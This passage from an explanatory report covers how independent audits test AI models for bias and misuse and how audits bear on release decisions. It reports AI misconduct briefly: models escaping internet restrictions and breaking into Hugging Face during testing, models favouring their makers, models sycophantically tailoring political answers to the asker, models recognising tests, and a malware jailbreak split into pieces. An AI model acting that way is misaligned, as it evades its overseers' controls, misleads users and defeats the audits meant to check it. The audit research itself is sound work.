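# Independent Audits of AI Models for Bias and Misuse, and Their Part in Release Decisions

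## What an AI audit is and what a release involves

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI model, a product built on one, or the company behind it against a stated claim or standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Other industries have long had similar audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or the food supply.

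Most of the audits described here concern bias or misuse. Bias is a systematic difference, unjustified by the task, in how a model treats or depicts people or subjects, as when a hiring assistant scores the same CV lower under a woman's name. Misuse is the use of a model by someone who intends harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails. Both concerns apply to everyday chatbots as well as to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time.

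### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People use these three terms loosely, and they are easiest to tell apart with an invented example. Suppose a company is a month away from launching a chatbot. The company claims in its draft launch document that the bot refuses requests for malware and gives men and women the same salary advice.

An evaluation tests what a model does or can do. A tester might send the model 1,000 requests for malicious code and find that it complies with 12, then send 500 pairs of salary questions that differ only in the person's first name and compare the salaries it suggests. The results are numbers that apply to those prompts and that version of the model.

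A clean audit result is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the strength of this evidence for a model that fails on none of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If the true failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, the clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence. The calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent trials, and applying the result to real use also requires assuming that the prompts resemble what real users type.

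An evaluation can also fail to produce the hoped-for number. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to put an upper bound on what the model could do.

Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people acting as adversaries. In the invented case, the red team gets two weeks with the chatbot and discovers on the third day that it will write the malware if the request is split into five innocent-looking pieces. This shows that the chatbot can fail, but not how many users would find the same method or whether the resulting code would help a criminal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current practice because the exercise stops once harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could put it to use. A red team that finds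 nothing has shown even less, only that its members did not break the chatbot in the time they had.

An auditor starts from the claim and checks whether the company ran the 1,000 prompts on the version it means to ship, whether a bot that complies 12 times in 1,000 can be said to "refuse" such requests, and what the engineers did about the five-piece trick. The auditor may rerun the tests or commission new ones, and then judges whether the claim holds, fails, or holds under certain conditions, as of a certain date. A good auditor also states how much confidence the work supports. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels.

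Definitions of an audit vary. *Audit Cards* (2025) defines it as any formal evaluation process that an organisation carries out on a model or system, and an evaluation as the test within that process. Brundage and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires a qualified examiner, evidence, and a claim or standard to check. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a release, because a model cannot pass or fail until someone has said what counts as passing. Confusing the terms may also do harm. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite a warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

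### Reviews by the company, by a contractor and by a third party

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) describes three traditional kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone that party hires, examines them, as when a city checks a face-recognition system it is buying. A third-party auditor is at least ostensibly independent and usually works to standards set in advance. Writers on AI have since changed the meaning of "second-party." In *FLARE-AI* (2026), it refers to an evaluator under contract, and the three kinds are points on a spectrum of independence.

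In that later usage, the chatbot company's own safety team is a first party, and the red-teaming firm it hires is a second party. A university group that buys an ordinary subscription and publishes what it finds is a third party. A firm that the company pays to give an honest opinion is harder to classify. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call this a third-party audit, while others would deny that it is external oversight at all because the company pays for it. A workable test is whether the reviewer has a stake in the result. Signing an agreement to get access need not create a stake, but hoping for next year's contract probably does.

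Former AI company staff who now examine models or companies from outside can hold any of these positions except the first. A researcher who leaves and joins an unconnected nonprofit may be a third party. The same researcher on a consulting contract with the old employer is a second party, and one who kept shares has a financial stake regardless of who pays their salary. Anthropic asks in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators hold no equity in a developer they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

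### Model, product and company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between a model and a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. OpenAI, which develops both, has its own practices that determine who may run unreleased models, who monitors them and who can delay a launch. An auditor can examine the model, the system or the company's practices, and a clean result for one does not apply to the others.

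Most testers reach a model through its application programming interface (API), the channel that software uses to query it, while the public mostly uses the chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both channels, within seconds of each other, to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine benchmarks, one of them a test of social bias, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive model versions, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts (the companies' hidden standing instructions) or changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The companies do not disclose exactly which version answers in the chat window, so an outside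 auditor usually cannot tell whether part of the gap comes from a different version of the model rather than from the product around it.

A model can also behave worse through the API than in the chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues at Princeton ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusion. Graders found flattery, escalation and similar faults in ChatGPT-4o to be nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat product. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the team retested one API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The study covers only 14 scenarios and its two human graders agreed only moderately, so the sizes of these differences are rough. Even so, auditors can't use a fixed correction to predict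 a product's behaviour from API results, and a result can become outdated within weeks.

Auditing a company's practices is different from auditing its models. In 2026 OpenAI models bypassed their restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to show what outside testers miss when they see only a model's interface. Even careful testing of the public chatbot would have revealed little about how OpenAI contained its unreleased models. Some reviewers now examine company practices directly. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But a company with excellent procedures can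 still release a biased model, so a review of its practices can't replace an audit of the model. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole by one component an "abstraction error".

### Release as a series of decisions

A release decision is any choice about who may use a model, in what form, with which safeguards and when. Safeguards here means refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Companies have released models in steps at least since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. They often follow the sequence below, though they can skip stages or stop at any of them.

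| Stage | Who can use the model | What the company can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Access, though not what the model has already done |
| Limited preview | Selected customers or testers | Access, one customer at a time |
| Paid interface (API) | Developers who build on the model | Access and safeguards, at some cost to products that depend on them |
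| Public product | Anyone who can open an account | The product, its filters and the model behind it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing that people have already copied |

The important boundary is the last one. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a company can update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or shut the model down as long as it keeps the weights on its own machines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a narrow group of customers, because the developer can then fix or withdraw every running copy with little disruption. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update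 of GPT-4o, which the company rolled back within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering.

Such a correction doesn't reach copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. They can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. A later audit finding can still warn users and inform the next release, but the developer cannot use it to fix the copies already in circulation.

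The Hugging Face break-in happened during the first stage, which is easy to overlook because nothing seems to have been released. Withdrawing access is always possible at that stage, but it does not undo a break-in.

Companies set out much of this in two documents. One is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to describe the model's risks and the tests done on it. The company writes the card, even where it quotes outside testers, so for an auditor it is a list of claims to check.

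A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which risks it measures and what it does at each level of risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks tend to leave outside testing to the company's discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Illinois, however, has now passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers.

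### Who does the reviewing in 2026

Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have examined models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. METR is the most prominent nonprofit evaluator, and in October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. University groups, such as the Princeton team that tested ChatGPT, often have no more access than a paying customer.

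Campaign and policy groups mostly put pressure on companies from outside. SaferAI, for example, publishes ratings of how companies manage risk. Its director, Henry Papadatos, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that voluntary disclosure by companies is not enough. Raji and colleagues credit nonprofits, journalists and academics with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but note that this work is not usually considered auditing.

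Commercial firms are entering the field with much more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside, and that each partner expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The other groups tend to include former laboratory staff. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. Critics saw the move as a sign of closeness, while defenders said that the field is small and that people from the laboratories know best how to test the models.

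There is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). Anyone who reads that a model has passed an independent audit therefore needs to know what the auditor measured, whether the test would have caught the failure that matters, and what the auditor could see. They also need to know who the auditor is, who chose and paid them, what they may publish, and what the company did differently once it had the findings. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that OpenAI's new outside assessors had much less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main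 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

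## How audits for bias are designed

An auditor testing a model for bias must first decide which kind to measure. Some auditors look for unequal decisions, such as a screening model inviting more men than women with the same experience to an interview. Others compare error rates between groups, since a face-analysis product may misread darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Auditors also look for demeaning depictions, such as an image labeller tagging photographs of people as animals, and for slant on contested subjects, such as a chatbot arguing more strongly for one party's policies. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim that a model was tested for bias is of little use unless the tester specifies which kinds.

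### Gaps, ratios and error rates

When a model makes decisions about people, the auditor first measures each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the model selects. The demographic parity gap is one group's rate minus the other's, and the selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate.

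To compare error rates, the auditor also has to know the right answer in each case. In hiring, the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts.

| Measure | Formula for groups A and B | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | selection rate of A − selection rate of B | Each decision and each person's group |
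| Selection-rate ratio | lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate | The same |
| Error-rate gap | error rate of A − error rate of B | The same, plus the correct decision in each case |

Suppose a hiring model reads applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 320 of the men and 270 of the women. The selection rates are 32% and 27%, so the gap is 5 percentage points. The ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.32, or 0.84, so the model passes the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 0.8.

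The gap could still be due to chance. To check, the auditor calculates its standard error, √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 1,000 + 0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 1,000), which is about 2 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. This interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically detectable even though the model passes the rule. The pass is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes values that would fail the rule.

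If the auditor could test only 200 applicants per group, and the model selected 64 men and 54 women, the gap and the ratio would be the same as before, but the interval would run from about −4 to 14 points, which includes zero. The auditor would have to report no statistically significant gap, and the company could quote that result even though the model treats women exactly as the first one did. Auditors who find no significant gap therefore need to report how large a gap their test could have detected.

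### Fairness measures can conflict

When two groups differ in how many of their members are qualified, a model usually can't satisfy every measure at once. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error-rate gaps are zero. Of 1,000 male applicants, 500 are qualified, but of 1,000 female applicants, only 300 are, perhaps because fewer women had the chance to train for the job. The model accepts 500 men (400 qualified and 100 not) and 380 women (240 qualified and 140 not). The selection-rate ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Its acceptances are also less reliable for women, since 63% of the women it accepts are qualified, compared with 80% of the men.

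The company could raise the number of women it accepts to 500. But only 300 women are qualified, so it would have to accept at least 200 of the 700 who are not. The false positive rate for women would then be at least 29%, against 20% for men, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a model cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups unless the groups have the same share of qualified people or the model predicts perfectly. This seems to be a reason for the auditor to pick the measure that fits the company's claim before seeing the results, and not a reason to call bias audits arbitrary, as some people do. A company that can choose the measure afterwards will often find one that it passes. If the company claims "We turn away no more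 qualified women than men", the auditor should compare false negative rates.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the auditor invents applicants and submits each CV twice, changing only a signal of group membership, usually the name. Both copies have the same qualifications, so a systematic difference in the decisions must come from the signal.

Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because callbacks were rare, the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, smaller than the 5 points in the invented example. But the ratio of the Black callback rate to the White one was about 0.67, well below four-fifths. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan,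 2026) takes this experiment as a model.

Audits can signal traits such as race or disability through details other than a name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including two that did this. In one, language models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. In the other, adding disability-related awards to an otherwise identical CV lowered GPT-4's ranking of it.

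Pairing also lets an auditor detect smaller gaps, because only the CVs that get different answers under the two names carry information. Suppose the auditor with the small budget sends 200 CVs under a man's name and again under a woman's. The model selects 50 of them under both names, 14 only under the man's and 4 only under the woman's. The totals are 64 and 54, as before, a gap that the unpaired comparison missed. If the name made no difference, the 18 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would turn up only about 3% of the time.

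*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such tests the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, but notes that they are expensive. An auditor needs dozens of matched CVs for each type of job and must repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model. Even a well-funded matched-pair test isolates only the effect of the signal. It does not predict how many women a company will hire from its real applicants, whose CVs differ in many other ways.

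### Face analysis, from Gender Shades to CLIP

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known audit of error rates. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

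Overall, the products were right about 88% to 94% of the time, but error rates varied widely when the faces were split by both gender and skin type. No product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, while the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. Splitting the faces by only gender or only skin type would have shown a smaller gap.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies not named in the first audit.

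| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had cut this error rate by between 18 and 30 points. Amazon's and Kairos's error rates were close to where the other three had started, which suggests that public naming made a difference. This isn't proof, because the first audit didn't include Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving. A company that knows which test is coming can also prepare specifically for it, and a lower error rate on the same photographs doesn't guarantee the same improvement on other faces.

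CLIP, an image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, made auditing harder because its users write the labels. A user gives CLIP a photograph and a list of phrases, and it picks the phrase that fits best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, acknowledged that the model had learned many social biases from training on unfiltered images and text from the internet.

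*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) measured some of CLIP's biases. It was OpenAI's examination of its own model. Five of the six authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The sixth, Jack Clark, listed the AI Index, with a note that he had done the work while at OpenAI.

The team had CLIP label 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, gender and age. CLIP could choose from 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

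| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people far more often than to any other group, but it gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people. An audit that used only one of these sets of labels would have ranked the groups quite differently depending on which set it used. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

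Results for young people were poor on both sets, so the team added "child" to the permitted labels. The share of people aged 10 to 19 given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their fifties, it fell only from 19.1% to 18.6%. The model was the same in both runs. A developer who builds a product on CLIP and forgets to include "child" will get the worse result, and OpenAI cannot test every list of labels that its users might write.

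The probability threshold for accepting a label also affected the results. In a test that used a list of 300 occupations to label photographs of members of the US Congress, a 4% threshold produced sensible labels such as "lawmaker" for both sexes. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

The paper's surveillance test measured whether CLIP could identify people from photographs of their faces, which nobody had trained it to do. Shown 8,000 photographs of celebrities, CLIP picked the right name from a list of 100 in 59.2% of cases, and from a list of 1,000 in 43.3%. Agarwal and colleagues note that specialised systems did better. They were concerned that CLIP had learned to do this from its general training data, so someone who wanted to identify people would no longer need to build a tool to do so. They couldn't compare groups on this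 test because the celebrity photographs lacked the necessary controls and contained mostly lighter-skinned faces.

### Hiring audits of language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 language models in the role of a human recruiter. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

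GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named one in 443. Dividing the difference by 24,024 gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no detectable gap. The pattern for gender was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.9 points and ten of the twelve later models with gender results favouring women.

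Nearly all of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of candidates, so a 2-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which answered yes for only about a quarter of candidates, with a rate 5.8 points higher for women than for men. That implies rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio just under 0.8. The choice between a ratio and a significance test has practical consequences because New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

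Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of hiring bias has reversed across model generations. Their results for the later models are solid for this task, but they compare those models with only one earlier model. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, which is not how every employer would use them.

Keita and colleagues asked a different question and got a result in the opposite direction. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by between 1% and 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, was more likely to choose women for interviews in the first but estimated that men would earn $899 more in the second.

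Part of the explanation is that Keita and colleagues varied descriptive wording between the versions, as well as names and pronouns. In one example, the woman is "understanding" and a "people manager", while the man is "technical" and a "technical lead". Many recruiters would say that those phrases describe different jobs. The team also ran a smaller test, with 300 CVs and four models, in which both versions had the same descriptions. The male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where the team could detect the effect of name and pronouns, it made up between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the rest came with the wording.

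Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much the results of bias audits depend on the format of the question. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

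The order of the list, however, did affect the ranking. The first candidate listed gained about 0.11 of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race on the ranking, though the study was too small to be sure that order mattered more than race. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first would have mistaken the effect of order for racial bias.

These three studies leave open whether language models discriminate in hiring, and they suggest that a general answer is unlikely. In simple yes-or-no screening, the recent models that researchers have tested show small gaps or none, and the gaps mostly favour women and Black applicants, but gaps in salary estimates can run in the opposite direction.

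### Political slant

Slant is harder to measure because contested questions have no right answer to count errors against. Auditors have tried several substitutes for a right answer.

One way to audit models for political bias is to ask the public whether their answers seem slanted. For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the most neutral. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. This method measures the slant users perceive, which matters to a company's reputation, but readers can also see slant in an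 accurate answer.

Another substitute is a questionnaire written for people. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish version, in which several leading chatbots took positions on statements from tests that election candidates fill in. In the United States, researchers compare models' answers with those of Democratic and Republican survey respondents.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a serious problem with these questionnaires, which is that models shift their answers toward the asker's apparent politics. They gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When one added sentence had the asker claim to be a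 conservative Republican and request the model's view, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

Their explanation is that the models adapt their answers to whoever they think is asking, and assume that an unidentified asker is a left-leaning researcher. In a follow-up test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

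The phrase "as a conservative Republican" can be read as an instruction to answer in character, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. The answers hardly moved when the asker was an "ordinary American", a student or a retiree, so the left lean is not just a product of the test. The study still undermines the practice of running a questionnaire once and reporting the score as the model's politics.

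*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) built the user's identity into whole conversations. A scripted user revealed a political view through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The audit ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, and within each topic only the user's views differed. Two AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 10, where 10 on abortion meant legal in all cases.

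Timoneda also treated refusals as a result in their own right, whereas other audits tend to discard them or score them as neutral. On abortion, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its average position moved from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 refused most of the time, and its answers ranged from about 4 for strong liberals to almost 0 for strong conservatives. Scoring each refusal as a neutral 5 would have made most of these systems look balanced.

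Each topic also helped to interpret the results on the others. Every system agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so the systems were able to take sides, even though they held back on abortion. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave the same firm answer whatever the user believed.

Some of the abortion figures are uncertain. Claude's 35% represents 48 of 139 answers. The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested, although the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. Timoneda tested the commercial systems through their APIs, and Wang and colleagues found that API answers can differ from those in the chat product.

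### Whether models protect their makers

A chatbot's answers about the company that built it are a special case of slant in which the company has an obvious interest. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 plausible user prompts, including requests for a summary and questions about whether the story was accurate or a reason to cancel a subscription. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness.

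Finke and Casper estimated how favourable each model is in general and how favourably models in general treat each story, then removed both effects to measure the extra favour that a company's models show towards their own maker. A simple average would mislead, because Grok might treat xAI, its maker, favourably because it treats every company that way, or because the stories about xAI happen to be mild. On Finke and Casper's measure, 0 means no extra favour, and 1 would mean that a model always defends its maker and always condemns everyone else.

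| Company | Extra favour towards itself | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are far too large to be due to chance, and the last three are consistent with no favouritism. The researchers registered their hypotheses and method before running the test. They also checked whether the judges favoured their own makers and found no sign of it.

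The Anthropic figure needs careful interpretation because Claude models sometimes doubted that a news story was real. A keyword search flagged such doubts in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. The models may have favoured their maker by doubting bad news about it more readily, or they may have been reacting to events that happened after their training ended. Finke and Casper tested the second explanation by adjusting for each model's training date, and the estimate barely changed.

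The study can't establish why the favouritism exists. A company might have trained for it, or it might be a side effect of training on material written by staff. It could also have emerged without anyone at the company directly causing it. At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. The favouritism may really have declined, or the newer models may be better at detecting tests.

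An ordinary user could not have noticed any of this, because a single answer defending Anthropic or xAI may be reasonable, and the pattern appears only across thousands of answers about many companies. The same is true of most of the hiring results.

### What companies' own bias tests left out

Companies also run bias tests before release. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten published self-audits (five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI). They use "self-audit" loosely to mean any series of evaluations a company carries out as part of a release. The ten documents contained 23 evaluations relevant to bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks.

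In 17 of the 23, the test assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech. Such tests are useful against people who want a chatbot to produce racist jokes, but they miss cases where a teacher or student asks for something innocent and gets a stereotype. One benchmark that Google and Anthropic used describes two pupils, Nancy and Donald, who stay behind after a maths class, and asks which of them is bad at maths. A model can learn to give the right answer, that nobody can tell, and still write stereotyped stories. Asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, a model in an earlier study by Shieh and others made John the star and Maria, who had just moved from Mexico, the one who struggled.

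A model can do harm by repeatedly giving Latino names to struggling characters in stories used across a class or school system, even if any one story is harmless. A test that grades one answer at a time will not detect this pattern. Shieh and Monroe-White found no company self-audit that examined realistic use in education, creative writing or public policy. They also criticise the companies for using AI models to score toxicity, because those models have biases of their own. In one case they cite, such a filter censored people who were describing racism they had experienced.

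The review is partly out of date because it covers documents only up to early 2024. Timoneda describes newer tests by OpenAI and Anthropic that compare answers to politically opposed versions of the same request. These are closer to matched pairs, but they vary the slant of the question rather than the identity of the user, so they would miss the differences Timoneda found. The review's criticism of one Anthropic evaluation is also too harsh. That evaluation varied age, gender and race in otherwise identical requests for a decision, the same design outside researchers use. The complaint that its scenarios were hypothetical also applies to most outside audits.

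### Artificial prompts and realistic ones

Employers don't ask models to rank four copies of the same CV, and models appear to recognise such requests as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests of this kind and asked what each had been for, 89% of the answers mentioned a test of fairness or bias. The models had also ranked the four candidates as equal every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so recognising a bias test may not explain the ties. A tie is the sensible answer when the CVs are identical, so this test doesn't show how a model treats race.

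The researchers therefore hid the comparison among CVs of varying quality. Only 2% of the answers then mentioned a fairness test, and the researchers still detected no racial gap. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but they had too little data to do so for lending and triage.

Other research suggests the opposite. According to Keita and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once a hiring prompt included realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, twice the largest gap that Gao and colleagues found. The studies used different models and materials, which may account for some of the disagreement. Disguising a test also does not necessarily make it realistic. Vohra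 and Ravikiran hid the purpose of their test, but kept the prompts short and used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

An auditor can't remove this uncertainty without seeing how people use the product, which depends on the access and data the company provides. But any auditor can take the precautions that Vohra and Ravikiran recommend, such as testing in several formats and planting a bias of known size to see whether the audit finds it. In their own test they planted a disparity of 0.50 and recovered 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. They also recommend checking that each group received the same applications. In one part of their study, rewording the instructions seemed to turn a small advantage for Black applicants into a penalty of 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had been attached to different CVs. When the researchers compared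 matching applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

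## How audits for misuse are designed

An auditor who tests a model for misuse asks whether the model can do the harmful task, whether it helps real people do the task better than they could without it, and whether the safeguards stop those people. The answers can differ for the same model. A chatbot may write flawless phishing emails but be little help to a fraudster who can copy good ones from the internet. Another may help fraudsters a great deal, but only the few who get past its filters.

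| Question | Usual test | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | The model attempts the task alone | Off |
| Does it help people do it? | Some people attempt the task with the model and others without it | Usually off |
| Do the safeguards stop them? | Testers ask for harmful help and try to get round refusals | On |

Auditors also measure a model's willingness, meaning how readily it complies with harmful requests. This covers only part of the third question, because refusal training is one of several safeguards. A model may comply with a request to write malware, but a separate filter may still block the answer.

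### From threat model to threshold

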